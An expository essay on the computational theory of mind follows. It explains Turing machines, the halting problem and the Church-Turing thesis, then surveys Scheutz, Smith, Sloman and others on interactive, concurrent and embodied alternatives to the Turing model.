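# Interactive, concurrent and embodied computation as alternatives to the Turing machine model of mind

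## The Turing machine and the computational theory of mind

Computationalism is the view that cognition is a kind of computation. On this view, when a person adds a column of figures, plans a journey or follows a sentence, the brain is computing in the same literal sense as a pocket calculator. In the seventeenth century, Thomas Hobbes guessed that thinking breaks down into simple operations that a suitable mechanism could perform. His guess became a workable hypothesis only after mathematicians settled, in the 1930s, what a computation is. *Computational Theory of Mind* (Colombo, 2026) describes computationalism as the main paradigm in cognitive science today, and as a cluster of positions whose holders disagree about which kinds of computation best explain the mind.

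The Turing machine was for a long time the standard model of computation in theories that the mind computes. Alan Turing introduced this abstract device in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936). Classical computationalism takes computation to be the rule-governed manipulation of symbols that a Turing machine performs. Other theorists agree that minds compute but use a different model. Some prefer interactive computation, in which the machine receives inputs and produces outputs while it runs. Others prefer concurrent computation, in which several processes overlap in time and communicate, or embodied computation, in which the body or its surroundings carry out part of the computation. These alternatives all respond to the Turing machine and to a particular way of applying it to minds. Matthias Scheutz gathered arguments for changing the model in a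 2002 collection, *Computationalism: New Directions*.

### How a Turing machine works

A Turing machine consists of a tape, a head and a table of rules. The tape is a row of squares that never runs out, and each square is blank or bears one symbol from a finite alphabet. The head scans one square at a time. At every moment the machine is in one of a finite number of internal states. Each rule has the form

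(state, symbol read) → (new state, symbol written, move)

where the move is one square left, one square right, or none. No two rules share the same left-hand side, so the current state and the scanned symbol together settle what happens next.

The following machine decides whether a string of 1s has even length. It has two working states, E and O, and starts in E on the leftmost 1.

| State | Symbol read | New state | Symbol written | Move |
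|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1 | O | blank | right |
| O | 1 | E | blank | right |
| E | blank | stop | Y | none |
| O | blank | stop | N | none |

On the string 111, the machine erases the first 1, moves right and goes into O. It erases the second 1 and goes back into E, then erases the third and goes into O again. The head has now reached a blank square, so the machine writes N, which is correct because three is odd, and stops. The same four rules would work on a string of a million 1s, though the machine's only record of the string is which of two states it is in, without keeping a count.

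This case is unusually simple because the head never turns back. Checking that a run of 1s is followed by an equally long run of 0s takes more than a fixed number of states, since the first run might be longer than the states can record. A Turing machine can do it by moving back and forth along the tape, crossing off a 1 at one end and a 0 at the other until every symbol is crossed off or one has no match. The tape serves as unlimited scratch paper, which lets a Turing machine do more than any device with a finite memory.

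Turing's own machines differed a little from the modern kind. They started on a blank tape and were meant never to stop, because they were designed to print the digits of a real number one after another. The first example in the 1936 paper has four states and prints alternating 0s and 1s for ever.

### The clerk behind the machine

In 1936 a "computer" was a person, often a clerk who worked through long calculations by rote. Turing wanted to know the limits of what such a person could do because of a problem that David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann had called the main problem of mathematical logic. The problem was to find a method that decides, for any formula of first-order logic (roughly, the logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not"), whether the formula is provable. Producing such a method would be enough to show that one exists, but showing that none exists requires knowing what counts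 as a method.

Turing started from a clerk doing a calculation by hand and removed everything the calculation doesn't need. The clerk writes in squares, as in a child's arithmetic book, but the squares can be arranged in a single row because calculation doesn't require two-dimensional paper. The number of different symbols must be finite, because some symbols in an infinite set would be too similar to tell apart. The clerk's "states of mind" must be finite in number for the same reason. The clerk can also take in only a limited number of symbols at a glance. For example, nobody can see at once whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number. Every operation can be broken into small steps that each change a single symbol or shift the clerk's attention by a limited distance. A machine with one internal state for each of the clerk's states of mind can then do the same calculation.

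The move from states of mind to machine states seems the weakest step in Turing's argument, but he offered a way to avoid it. He described a clerk who does only one step at a sitting and leaves a note of instructions for the next. The note replaces the state of mind, and it consists only of symbols. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), Kurt Gödel still objected that Turing had ignored that the mind in use is "not static, but constantly developing", so that its distinguishable states might grow without limit. This objection seems irrelevant to the analysis of rote work, since a clerk who follows fixed rules is not supposed to develop. It has more force against using the model of the clerk as a model of the whole mind.

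Two results followed. The first is that a single machine can compute anything that any other Turing machine can. A machine's table of rules is a finite text, so another machine can take it as input. In Turing's code, the rule "in state 1, on a blank square, print 0, move right and go into state 2" becomes the number 3133253117. A universal machine starts with another machine's code on its tape, looks up the rules in that code, and prints whatever the other machine would print. Its instructions and data share one memory, as they have in almost every computer since.

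The second result is that no Turing machine can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, from the code of any machine and its starting tape, whether that machine ever stops. If some machine P could do this, it could be used to build another machine, Q, that takes the code of any machine M and uses P to determine whether M stops when started on its own code. Q then runs forever if M would stop, and stops if M would run forever. When Q is started on its own code, it must therefore stop if and only if it runs forever. This is a contradiction, so P cannot exist.

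The halting problem is usually credited to Turing, but Martin Davis posed it in this form in the early 1950s. Turing's proof dealt with machines that are supposed to print digits forever, and asked whether a given machine ever stops producing them. He imagined a machine that tests every code number in turn to see whether it belongs to a machine that prints forever, and copies one digit from each machine that passes. When it reaches its own code number, it can find the digit it needs only by first finding that same digit, so it gets no further. From this Turing derived his answer to Hilbert's problem, that no Turing machine can decide provability in first-order logic. Alonzo Church, in Princeton, had published the same conclusion a few months earlier, without mentioning machines.

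### What the Church-Turing thesis covers

The theorem proves that no Turing machine can solve Hilbert's problem. To conclude that no effective method can solve it, we also need the Church-Turing thesis, the claim that a Turing machine can compute every function whose values a person could calculate by an effective method. A method is effective if it consists of a finite number of exact instructions, gives its result after finitely many steps, needs no equipment beyond paper and pencil, and requires no insight or ingenuity from the person following it.

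Since "insight" has no mathematical definition, the thesis is not an ordinary theorem. Part of its support comes from the agreement between different definitions of the calculable functions. Church had defined them by repeated substitution, and others had defined them by recursion, which builds each value up from earlier ones. These definitions look nothing like Turing's, but they and every serious attempt since have picked out the same functions. This agreement is impressive, but the logician Georg Kreisel pointed out that it could in principle hide a shared mistake. Turing's analysis of the clerk supports the thesis independently of the agreement, which may be why Gödel, who had found Church's proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory", accepted the thesis only after Turing's work appeared.

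The Church-Turing thesis is about what a person can compute by rote with pencil and paper. It is not about brains, or about what machines in general can do, a separate claim that Turing's student Robin Gandy distinguished from it in 1980. The various definitions of computability were all attempts to capture what a person can do by rote, and they would agree just as well if some physical device could do more. Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, was therefore wrong to infer from their agreement that every general notion of mechanism leads to the same class of input-output functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the thesis makes clear that whether a Turing machine can simulate a physical system depends on the laws of physics, and that Church and Turing's arguments have no bearing on the question. John Searle was therefore also wrong to argue in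 1992 that, given Church's thesis, it follows trivially that a digital computer can simulate the operations of the brain.

The philosopher Jack Copeland uses the term "Church-Turing fallacy" for the inference from the Church-Turing thesis to the claim that the mind is computational. Computationalism may be true, but it needs evidence other than the thesis. Even specialists can end up with the fallacy in print. *Did I Commit the Church-Turing Fallacy?* describes how its author, who had written an encyclopedia entry on artificial intelligence, opened the finished volume and was astonished to find a sentence saying, in effect, that stored-program computers can reproduce mental processes if Turing's thesis is correct.

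### From machine tables to minds

Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts were the first to propose something like a Turing machine as a model of the mind, in a 1943 paper that treated neurons as simple logical switches. Hilary Putnam brought the idea into philosophy in the 1960s. At that time, philosophers who wanted a scientific account of a mental state such as pain had two main options. They could identify it with a disposition to behave in certain ways or with a physical state of the brain. *The nature of mental states* (Putnam 1975, first published in 1967) proposed a third option, that pain is a functional state of the whole organism. On this view, a state is pain because of the part it plays in the organism's workings, whatever the organism is made of. Philosophers call the view machine-state functionalism because Putnam used a machine table to specify that part.

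Putnam's main argument is that if pain is a physical-chemical state of the brain, then the same state must occur in mammals, reptiles and octopuses when they are in pain, and must never occur in a creature that cannot feel pain. The same has to hold for hunger and every other mental state. A single mental state with different physical bases in two species would refute the theory, and Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that there is one. He admitted that evolution might have produced the same chemistry everywhere, much as it produced nearly identical eyes in octopuses and mammals, but he thought this was a great deal to assume.

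*What is functionalism?* (Block, 1996) uses a two-state automaton to show how a state can be defined by its role. The automaton outputs "Odd" or "Even" after each 1 it receives. If it receives a 1 in its first state, S1, it outputs "Odd" and moves to the second state, where another 1 makes it output "Even" and return to S1. S1 is defined entirely by these relations to inputs, outputs and the other state, so it could be a position of gears in one machine and a voltage in another. Functionalists think that pain is like S1, but defined by a vastly larger table that includes injuries, groans, worries and the wish for the pain to stop.

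Putnam's formal model was a probabilistic automaton rather than a strict Turing machine. Its table gives the probability of each possible next state, and it has "sensory inputs" and "motor outputs" in place of a tape. So the first philosophical version of the theory already connected the thinker to its surroundings, at least formally, and not every computationalist has treated the mind as isolated from its environment.

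Ned Block and Jerry Fodor found two faults in this picture in 1972. The table has finitely many states, but there seems to be no limit to the number of different thoughts a person could have, apart from the limits of memory and lifespan. The states also have no internal structure, so the theory doesn't explain why anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Neither fault is necessarily fatal, and a functionalist might deny that the theory has to explain the second. Still, both suggest that Putnam identified thoughts with the wrong part of the machine. A Turing machine also has a tape, where a few symbols can combine into endlessly many strings.

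Fodor took that course in *The Language of Thought* (1975), proposing that we think in an inner language, often called Mentalese, with a finite vocabulary and rules for combining its words. To believe that John loves Mary is to stand in a relation to an inner sentence made up of JOHN, LOVES and MARY. Someone who can combine those words can also form MARY LOVES JOHN, and the finite vocabulary and rules can produce an unlimited number of thoughts. On this view, reasoning is a Turing-style computation that stores and transforms inner sentences according to their form. Fodor did not need Putnam's claim that a mental state is defined entirely by its place in a machine table. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* separates the two doctrines, since many philosophers have assumed that accepting computational mental processes means accepting functional definitions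 of mental states.

Newell and Herbert Simon came to a similar view by building programs. Their Logic Theorist of 1956 proved 38 of the first 52 theorems of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the foundations of mathematics, and in one case found a simpler proof. In 1976 they proposed the hypothesis that a physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action. A physical symbol system is a physical machine that creates, stores and modifies structures built out of symbols. If they were right, any large enough system of this kind could be intelligent with the right organisation, and anything intelligent would turn out to be such a system. Newell and Simon offered the physical symbol system hypothesis as an empirical law, which later evidence might overturn.

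### Three claims that go by one name

By the 1980s, people used "the mind is a computer" to make at least three different claims, and arguments for one often don't support the others.

Jerry DeJohn and Eric Dietrich defend computationalism in *Subvert the Dominant Paradigm!*, a combative review of Scheutz's collection. They take it to be the hypothesis that the best explanation of cognition is the "algorithmic execution of Turing-computable functions". A psychologist starts from something a creature can do, analyses that capacity into simpler functions, and shows how these interact to turn input into output. The hypothesis leaves open which functions they are and what kind of representations they work on. It also leaves out emotion and consciousness, at least for now.

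The claim that a Turing machine could simulate a mind does not imply computationalism, and Searle accepted the first while rejecting the second. Meteorologists simulate storms without concluding that storms compute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010) gives rocks, rivers and planetary systems as further examples of things that computers can model but that do not seem to compute. The reverse inference is safer but limited. If cognition is the execution of Turing-computable functions, then some Turing machine produces the same outputs from the same inputs, but it does not follow that a Turing machine could simulate any part of the mind that isn't cognition.

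The third claim is that the mind is organised like a Turing machine, or like an ordinary serial computer that carries out one instruction after another. DeJohn and Dietrich call this "computerism" and reject it. They think a mind might run on a massively parallel processor, a continuous one, or something no one has thought of, and they consider it extremely unlikely that a serial digital computer could run one. Most computationalists agree with them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the computational theory of mind, no one regards Turing's exact formalism as a plausible model of mental activity. A Turing machine has unlimited memory, which brains lack, and it must pass every intermediate square to reach a distant one, which would make recall hopelessly slow. David Chalmers adds that most Turing machines are not programmable, so the common objection that the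 brain is not a general-purpose computer fails.

Connectionism shows why the distinction is useful. In the 1980s many psychologists turned to neural networks, in which many simple units pass activation along weighted connections. Many of them saw this as a break with the classical theory, and it was one as a claim about organisation. But researchers run these networks on ordinary digital computers, so the functions they compute are Turing-computable, and DeJohn and Dietrich can accept them without changing their definition.

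DeJohn and Dietrich insist that their hypothesis could turn out false even with such a broad definition, and describe two discoveries that would refute it. The first is that a cognitive system executes a function that no Turing machine can compute. The second is that a cognitive system routinely and quickly solves arbitrarily large instances of the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest route through a set of cities), for which no one knows an efficient general method. Neither example is convincing. A Turing machine can solve any instance of the travelling salesman problem, given time, so a mind that did it quickly would challenge beliefs about how fast the problem can be solved, but not the claim about which functions a mind can compute. The first discovery conflicts with what DeJohn and Dietrich argue a few pages later, that no one could ever recognise a machine more powerful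 than Turing's because every test would be consistent with its being a large Turing machine. If they are right, no one could show that a mind is such a machine either.

Their definition also implies that a model of computation that allows interaction or concurrency competes with the third claim but need not conflict with the first. If supporters of such models disagree with DeJohn and Dietrich, it is about whether a list of functions is enough to explain a mind.

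### What psychology gained, and what the model omits

The Turing machine appealed to psychologists because its machine table can be applied without being understood. Before it, anyone who explained reasoning by inner rules had to say who reads and applies them, and the answer tended to be another reasoner inside the first. Turing described a machine that finds all the provable formulas of first-order logic, one after another, using rules that depend only on the shapes of symbols. The machine therefore produces valid inferences through steps that require no intelligence.

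Universality meant that the theory did not need a new mechanism for every mental skill. If one fixed machine can carry out any effective procedure when given suitable instructions, then the ability to learn chess, algebra and the rules of a tax return need not be a mystery, even if the mind is not a universal machine. Independence from hardware gave psychologists a subject matter of their own. They could describe memory as stored symbols and operations on them, and test that theory while neuroscientists were still working out what neurons do. The same theory might also hold for an octopus or a robot. But this independence also left open how the brain carries out the computations, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry acknowledges that no well-confirmed theory yet explains how neural activity implements Turing-style computation.

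The model also has provable limits. Turing machines can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, but there are too many functions from whole numbers to whole numbers to number this way, so Turing machines compute only a tiny portion of them. Nor can any Turing machine tell provable formulas from unprovable ones in every case. If classical computationalism is true, then no amount of training will give a logician an infallible routine for doing so, which is a more definite consequence than most theories in psychology have.

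These advantages came from an idealisation. With his clerk in mind, Turing left out time and outside events. The steps of a Turing machine have an order but no duration, and the clerk can stop in the middle of a sum, forget about it, come back later and get the same answer. Once the machine has started, nothing appears on the tape except what the machine writes there. Turing also defined a "choice machine", which at certain points cannot continue until an external operator makes an arbitrary choice, but he limited the paper to automatic machines because they were all he needed for the question he was asking.

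A living thinker differs from the clerk in other ways too. It takes in light through the retina and acts by contracting muscles, whereas the machine reads and writes symbols. Many processes go on in a brain at once, while the machine has one head and takes one step at a time. A limb can be at any angle, but the machine's symbols have no intermediate values. The machine has no body to feed or protect. Its symbols also do not have to stand for anything. The parity machine follows the same table whether its 1s count sheep, count days or are meaningless scratches.

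Petters and Jung (2024), in *We should only look for the Computational Mind beyond the scope of...*, list seven ways to enrich the Turing machine model: interaction with the outside world, concurrency, processes that run indefinitely, operation in real time, richer input such as sensor data, true randomness, and a system's ability to examine its own processing. They accept the Church-Turing thesis and hold that none of the seven enlarges the set of functions a machine can compute. In their view, the additions increase expressiveness, the range of processes and structures that a formalism can represent.

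## What Scheutz, Smith and Sloman say the Turing machine leaves out

By the 1990s many critics saw the omissions in Turing's model as a reason to give up the idea that minds compute. In *Computationalism*, Scheutz (2002) blamed the model instead. His opening chapter, "Computationalism—The Next Generation", takes its title from the second *Star Trek* television series and likens older versions of the theory to the first series. DeJohn and Dietrich replied that *Star Wars* was a better comparison because, in their view, the book flirts with the Dark Side.

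Scheutz starts the history of computation long before Turing. Hobbes and Leibniz thought of reasoning as calculation with signs that stood for things, and seventeenth-century instrument makers were building physical devices that computed. The logicians of the 1930s defined computation without reference to what the signs meant or to the physical machinery, and classical computationalists then used that definition as an account of thought. The objection to this, in MIT Press's description of the collection, is that a purely abstract and syntactic definition neglects the real-time, embodied constraints a thinker has to cope with.

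Scheutz proposes keeping computationalism but reforming the notion of computation. Critics had argued that minds are not computations because minds are embodied and act under time pressure, while computations are not embodied and do not act under time pressure. But a laptop also has a body of sorts, has to respond to its keyboard in time, and stores symbols that stand for things outside it. If the standard definition of computation leaves out these features, it is inadequate for laptops as well as for minds, and the critics have refuted only a poor description of computing.

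This is a good reply to the critics, but to reform the notion of computation, Scheutz also needs a way to tell which of a computer's interactions with the world are part of the computation. A laptop has weight and gives off heat, for example, but nobody thinks these are part of its computing.

### Smith on computers as part of the world

In his chapter, the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith sets the most demanding requirements for a theory of computation. *Brian Cantwell Smith on "What Is Computing?"* (Rapaport, 2010) lists them along with the chapter's theses. An adequate theory must cover "computation in the wild", which includes everything people build and do with computers, explain the concepts it relies on, such as representation, and provide a foundation for the computational theory of mind.

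Smith tests seven accounts of computing against these requirements. One identifies computing with what abstract machines can do. The others identify it with executing algorithms, calculating functions, the behaviour of digital machines with finitely many states, information processing, the workings of Newell and Simon's physical symbol systems, or manipulating symbols without regard to their meaning. He rejects all seven because none explains how a computer's symbols come to be about anything.

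Smith's most specific objection is to formal symbol manipulation, the account closest to classical computationalism. On that account, a machine responds to the shapes of its symbols, while the things they stand for are elsewhere and make no difference to the process. This fits a clerk doing sums, since numbers have no physical effect on the work, but it fits an ordinary computer much less well. An entry in a disk's directory stands for a file on the same disk, and the machine uses the entry to find, change or erase the file. A program that controls a furnace stores a figure for the room's temperature, and its output changes that temperature. Smith calls real computing "participatory" because computers belong to the world their symbols are about and can often act on the things those symbols stand for.

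Smith also reverses the usual reading of Turing's theory, in which the marks on the tape represent numbers and the theory is about which functions of numbers a machine can compute. Smith thinks the theory uses numbers to represent marks. Turing's own code gives this some support, since 3133253117 is used there to label a rule, and its arithmetical properties don't matter. If Smith is right, the theory is about how one physical arrangement can turn into another, and he concludes that it is a "mathematical theory of the flow of causality".

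Smith's conclusion is hard to reconcile with Aaron Sloman's chapter in the same collection and with his earlier work. Petters and Jung report that Sloman thinks the formal concept of computation involves only structure, not process, causation or time. Smith and Sloman may be talking about different things. A Turing machine's history is a sequence of configurations, which a mathematician can study like the lines of a proof, without anything happening. The same mathematics becomes informative about causes once someone builds the machine. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the relation between abstract computation and computation in physical systems is not part of the mathematical theory. So Smith has found a use for the theory, perhaps the best one, but Sloman better describes what its definitions contain.

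Smith kept working on these questions until his death. In *Computational Reflections*, which MIT Press published in 2026, he imagines a computer whose memory has two parts, one for a program and one for data. Changing the contents of either part will usually change what the computer does. We describe one change as running the same program on different data and the other as running a different program on the same data, but Smith holds that nothing in the patterns of bits justifies the difference. In simple cases, we can distinguish the two parts physically, because the processor takes its instructions from only one of them. This doesn't work when the processor is running an interpreter, a program that reads and carries out another program, which the processor handles as data.

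The example supports Smith's view that computing always combines meaning and mechanism. It is less clear whether the example supports his most radical thesis, that computers are not a natural kind (a class that exists in nature independently of our interests, like gold or protons), so there can be no theory of computation. Smith welcomed this conclusion. He thought a theory of computers would have to be a theory of meaningful artefacts in general, and so of practically everything. The 2026 book recommends that we stop treating computation as a basic category and study the whole range of active, meaningful, physically embodied systems.

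DeJohn and Dietrich think that Smith has moved the goalposts "clear out to the parking lot". They say that asking a theory of computation to explain how people use computers is like blaming the theory of gravity for not explaining why people build aeroplanes as they do. They also question Smith's assumption that the world comes already sorted into natural kinds, without which his conclusion would not require a theory of everything. Both complaints have some force. There are good theories of engines and bridges, which are not natural kinds either. But neither complaint applies to the directory and the furnace, which are cases of ordinary computing and not of its place in society. Even if a theory of computation need not explain office life, it should still account for a program that deletes the file it refers to.

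Other philosophers require less of a theory of computation than Smith does. Fresco (2008), in *An Analysis of the Criteria for Evaluating Adequate Theories of Computation*, compares Smith's requirements with those of Gualtiero Piccinini, who wants a theory to identify computation as a matter of fact and to explain a computer's behaviour. A theory might do both without explaining meaning. Shagrir writes in *The Nature of Physical Computation* that many philosophers have settled in recent years on a mechanistic account of computing, though he defends a view that gives meaning an essential role. Smith's question therefore remains open, though few have accepted his answer.

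His answer is also hard to reconcile with Scheutz's project. If computation is not a distinct category, then "the mind is a computer" no longer places minds in a particular category. It means only that minds and computers are both meaningful physical systems, which many opponents of computationalism would accept.

### Agre and the builder's point of view

Philip Agre, who worked in artificial intelligence before he began studying the field itself, looked at the habits of people who build systems. Agre (1997) held that computational work rests on "the practitioner's evolving sense of what can be built and what cannot". His chapter in Scheutz's collection, "The Practical Logic of Computer Work", examines pairs of ideas that builders use to divide up a problem, such as mind and body, abstract and concrete, or plan and behaviour.

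Research on planning shows what can go wrong with such a pair. A programmer who separates the plan from the behaviour writes one part of the system to work out a sequence of actions and another to carry it out. This works in a world that stays still. In a kitchen with other people, the plan soon stops matching the situation, and the programmer has to add checks, repairs and new rounds of planning until the original division accounts for little of how the system works. Agre considered it impossible to discard the existing techniques, and wanted to follow their logic until their internal tensions made room for alternatives.

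Unlike Smith's argument, Agre's needs no general theory of meaning. A system's failure is evidence about the ideas that went into it, but the evidence is indirect. A system may fail because of a bad idea or only because it has too little memory, and builders often can't tell which until someone succeeds.

### Sloman's case against relevance

In *The irrelevance of Turing machines to artificial intelligence*, Sloman (2002), a philosopher who had long worked in artificial intelligence, concludes that the field's practice would have been much the same if nobody had ever described a Turing machine.

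Sloman begins by arguing that computers came out of two separate lines of development. One produced machines that control physical processes or handle information in practical work, such as clocks, steam engine governors, weaving machines, and the machines Herman Hollerith built to process census returns. The other produced machines for abstract operations such as arithmetic, and Turing's work belongs to this second line. Sloman thinks that the features of computers that matter most to artificial intelligence owe a great deal to the first line, and that the two lines would have met without the theory of computability.

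The claim is plausible but overstated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Modern History of Computing* records that the first computing machines in wide use were analog devices, which represented quantities by physical magnitudes, and that people at Bletchley Park, the British wartime codebreaking centre, still discussed Charles Babbage's plan for a general-purpose calculating engine over meals. So the idea of such a machine did not depend on Turing. But Sloman also wrote that the development of computers "owed nothing" to the idea of a Turing machine, which can't be right. Turing designed an electronic computer in 1945, and Max Newman, who had read Turing's 1936 paper before publication, founded the laboratory at Manchester where a stored program first ran in 1948. Sloman's argument needs only the weaker claim that computers would have arrived anyway.

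He next separates a machine's need for energy from its need for information. A farmer pushing a hand plough supplies both the force and the steering. A worker or an engine drives a punched-card loom, while the cards determine which threads rise. Once designers could supply energy and information separately, they could make the information more complicated without making the machine stronger, and could store it, copy it or let the machine produce some of it. A machine can also be independent in its energy supply or in its use of information without being independent in both. A wound clock carries its own energy but cannot detect that it is slow. A robot may depend on a power cable and still decide for itself where to look.

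Turing's machine has no energy requirement. This need not be a defect for Sloman's purposes, since he is mainly interested in how machines use information. Thórisson (2013) objects more strongly in *Reductio ad Absurdum*, arguing that the Turing model has led computer science to treat time and energy as side issues, although managing them poses the greatest difficulties for living things.

Sloman brings time into his argument by distinguishing ballistic from online control. An archer's control of an arrow is ballistic, because the archer can aim it but cannot correct it after letting go. A person threading a needle uses online control, watching the thread and adjusting the hand throughout. A steam governor also works online. As the engine speeds up, two spinning weights swing outward and partly close the valve, which slows the engine. A Turing machine receives nothing from outside once it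 has started, so it is ballistic with respect to its surroundings.

Psychologists encounter the same distinction when they build models. Petters and Jung cite Matthew Schlesinger and Domenico Parisi, who contrast two ways for a model to receive information. In offline sampling, the experimenter presents a series of independent inputs, and the model's response to one has no effect on the next. This resembles a laboratory experiment that shows a volunteer pictures in random order. In online sampling, the model's response changes what it will encounter. An infant who turns toward a noise sees something different, which affects where it turns next. A modeller who uses only offline sampling will record inputs and responses but not how the responses affect later inputs.

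Sloman makes a related distinction between internal operations, such as adding two stored numbers, and external ones, such as closing a valve. A brain does both all the time, and much of its internal activity has to finish before some external event does. He concludes that the study of intelligence needs an account of machines that acquire, store and transform information and use it for control, and that the mathematics of Turing machines supplies very little of this.

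### What a mind-like machine needs

The positive half of Sloman's chapter describes features that computers and brains share. A machine with these features has a very large number of possible internal states, which its own processes can inspect and change. Some of these states determine how the machine behaves, so it can monitor and revise its own rules of behaviour. What it does next depends on conditions it can test. Sensors and motors connect it to its surroundings, and it runs several processes at once, so it can, for example, keep its balance while it considers where to go.

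None of these descriptions mentions a Turing machine, but a Turing machine has several of the features. Every rule in its table is conditional, and its tape is a store that it can read and change. A universal machine can even alter the coded program it is following, if its designer leaves that part of the tape open to change. The features it lacks are a connection to its surroundings and simultaneous processes. Sloman could reply that people who wanted conditional behaviour or self-modification did not need to learn about them from Turing, but that reply concerns where engineers get their ideas, not what Turing's model can represent.

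Sloman's most useful idea for the philosophy of mind is that a mind is a virtual machine running on the brain. A virtual machine exists because of the activity of another machine, but we describe it in its own terms. For example, a chess program moves its king because a bishop is threatening it. Nobody who opened the computer would find a king, a bishop or a threat, yet the threat explains the move, and the same explanation would hold on a computer made of quite different parts. He thinks that mental states belong to a virtual machine of this kind, and that their effects on each other and on behaviour are as real as those in software.

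This is a kind of functionalism, but it improves on the version that Putnam took from automata. Putnam's machine is in only one total state at a time. A person can be hungry, believe it is raining and want to finish a letter at the same time, and any of these can change while the others stay the same. Sloman's *Beyond Turing Equivalence* (1996) therefore starts from systems with many sub-states that vary independently and act on one another, some resembling beliefs and others desires.

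A defender of machine tables could combine all the sub-states into one overall state. If a system has ten parts and each can be in any of ten conditions, the combined table needs 10<sup>10</sup>, or ten billion, states. This table predicts the same behaviour, but it no longer shows that hunger affected the decision to stop writing while the belief about the rain did not. To recover that information, someone would have to compare many rows and work out which parts of each state make a difference.

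A standard difficulty with causes of this sort is that if the electronics are enough to produce every movement of the pieces on the screen, it is not obvious what is left for the threat to cause. Sloman's comparison with software shows that minds are not a special case, though it does not solve the problem. Anyone who denies on these grounds that a belief can cause an action should also deny that a bug can crash a program.

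### Building minds and explaining them

DeJohn and Dietrich accept a good deal of this, including Sloman's history. They agree that researchers in artificial intelligence, psychology and linguistics don't need Turing machines in their daily work, but they deny that this makes Turing machines irrelevant. Someone can always ask, more abstractly, what kind of machine acquires, stores, transforms and uses information, and they think the answer is a Turing machine. In their view, the theory of Turing machines describes what cognitive scientists are doing at a higher level, and that description can be correct even if those scientists never consult it.

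They are right that something can be irrelevant to building minds and still be relevant to explaining them. Engineers built steam engines for more than a century before Sadi Carnot worked out, in 1824, the limit on how much work any heat engine can extract from heat. His theory also applied to all the engines built before it.

Their own answer is harder to accept. Since a running Turing machine acquires no information, DeJohn and Dietrich must mean only that the functions such an engine computes are Turing-computable. That may well be true of minds, but it is just as true of a payroll program, so it doesn't explain what makes something a mind. DeJohn and Dietrich themselves deny that their hypothesis is a theory of mind.

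They also reply to Copeland, whose chapter asks whether minds could compute more than Turing machines can. They concede that people, with their limited memory and lifespans, are really finite-state machines, which are much simpler than Turing machines. They still prefer to theorise in terms of Turing-computable functions because this gives them more freedom to describe human creativity and reasoning. That is a sensible way to choose an idealisation, even though no brain has a Turing machine's unlimited tape. The same reasoning allows Sloman to add sensors and simultaneous processes, which every brain does have, because they help him explain perception and action.

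Sloman's stronger argument, which does not rely on history, is that the Turing notion of computation is too general to explain intelligence. In *Beyond Turing Equivalence* he objects that many computations involve nothing mental, and that some are only abstract structures rather than processes. To explain intelligence, he thinks, we need to combine computation with the idea of a machine, and to classify machines by their architectures, meaning their parts and how those parts affect each other. This argument succeeds in showing that the Turing machine is insufficient. But "irrelevant" is too strong a word, because Turing's model still explains how a mechanism can follow rules that it doesn't understand.

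In *The Myth of the Turing Machine*, Eliasmith (2002) finds the opposite mistake among functionalists. He argues that their standard case for multiple realizability, the claim that different physical systems can have the same mental states, relies on the properties of Turing's universal machine and contains a logical flaw. Universality guarantees that one machine can reproduce another's outputs, but for a functionalist, having the same mental states also requires having the same internal organisation.

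### The same functions, a different range of processes

Petters and Jung restate Sloman's complaint in terms of the expressiveness of programming languages, a notion they take from the computer scientist Matthias Felleisen's 1991 work. Felleisen asked whether a programmer can replace a language feature by rewriting code locally, or must reorganise the whole program to do without it. Two languages can differ greatly in this respect even if they compute exactly the same functions.

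They draw an analogy with bricks and houses. Bricks of clay, concrete and stone are interchangeable for most purposes, and someone might state a "Church-Turing thesis for bricks". That would not make all houses equivalent, because houses also have windows and pipes, and an arch has properties that no brick has. In this analogy, the seven variations are what Petters and Jung add to the bricks.

| Variation | What it adds to a Turing machine | Illustration |
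|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Input can interrupt a process that is under way | Dropping one task when another becomes urgent |
| Concurrency | Several processes run at once, at varying speeds | A network of agents that exchange messages |
| Continuity | The process never delivers a final output | An operating system |
| Real time | Steps have durations | Recognising a double-click |
| Richer input | Sensor readings, continuous quantities, endless streams | A camera or a thermometer |
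| Indeterminacy | True randomness | A hardware random-number generator |
| Self-reflection | A program can examine its own structure | Telling the call fun(7) from the call fun(3+4) |

Some items in the table are stronger examples than others of what the Turing machine leaves out. Turing designed his original machines to print digits for ever, so his model already includes processes without a final output, although a thesis about finite answers does not cover them. Theorists have long studied Turing machines with random steps, and Putnam's model of the mind was probabilistic from the beginning. A camera is equipment rather than a feature of a formalism. Interaction, concurrency and real time are the strongest cases, because each concerns how a process relates to events it does not control.

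In the example of self-reflection, the expressions 7 and 3+4 stand for the same number, so no function of numbers can distinguish them. A Lisp routine can, because it can examine an expression before it is evaluated, but a Java method that receives an integer cannot. An ordinary Turing machine can also tell the two apart if its tape contains the expressions themselves, since they consist of different symbols. Whether a program can distinguish them therefore depends on what the programmer has chosen to count as the input. Petters and Jung hope that this kind of self-reflection could give a program a sort of internal meaning, and they use it against Searle's argument that running a program can never produce understanding. The example alone is too weak to support that objection.

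Petters and Jung also give a case in which formalisms differ even in the functions they compute. Some programming languages guarantee that every program stops with an answer. In any such language one can list all the programs that take a whole number and return one, and call the functions they compute f<sub>1</sub>, f<sub>2</sub>, f<sub>3</sub> and so on. Now define

g(n) = f<sub>n</sub>(n) + 1

Anyone can calculate g(n) by finding the nth program, running it on n and adding one, and the calculation always ends. But g differs from every f<sub>n</sub> at n, so no program in the language computes it. Each language whose programs always stop therefore misses some function that another such language could include. Turing machines and their rivals can all compute the same functions only because they also allow programs that never stop.

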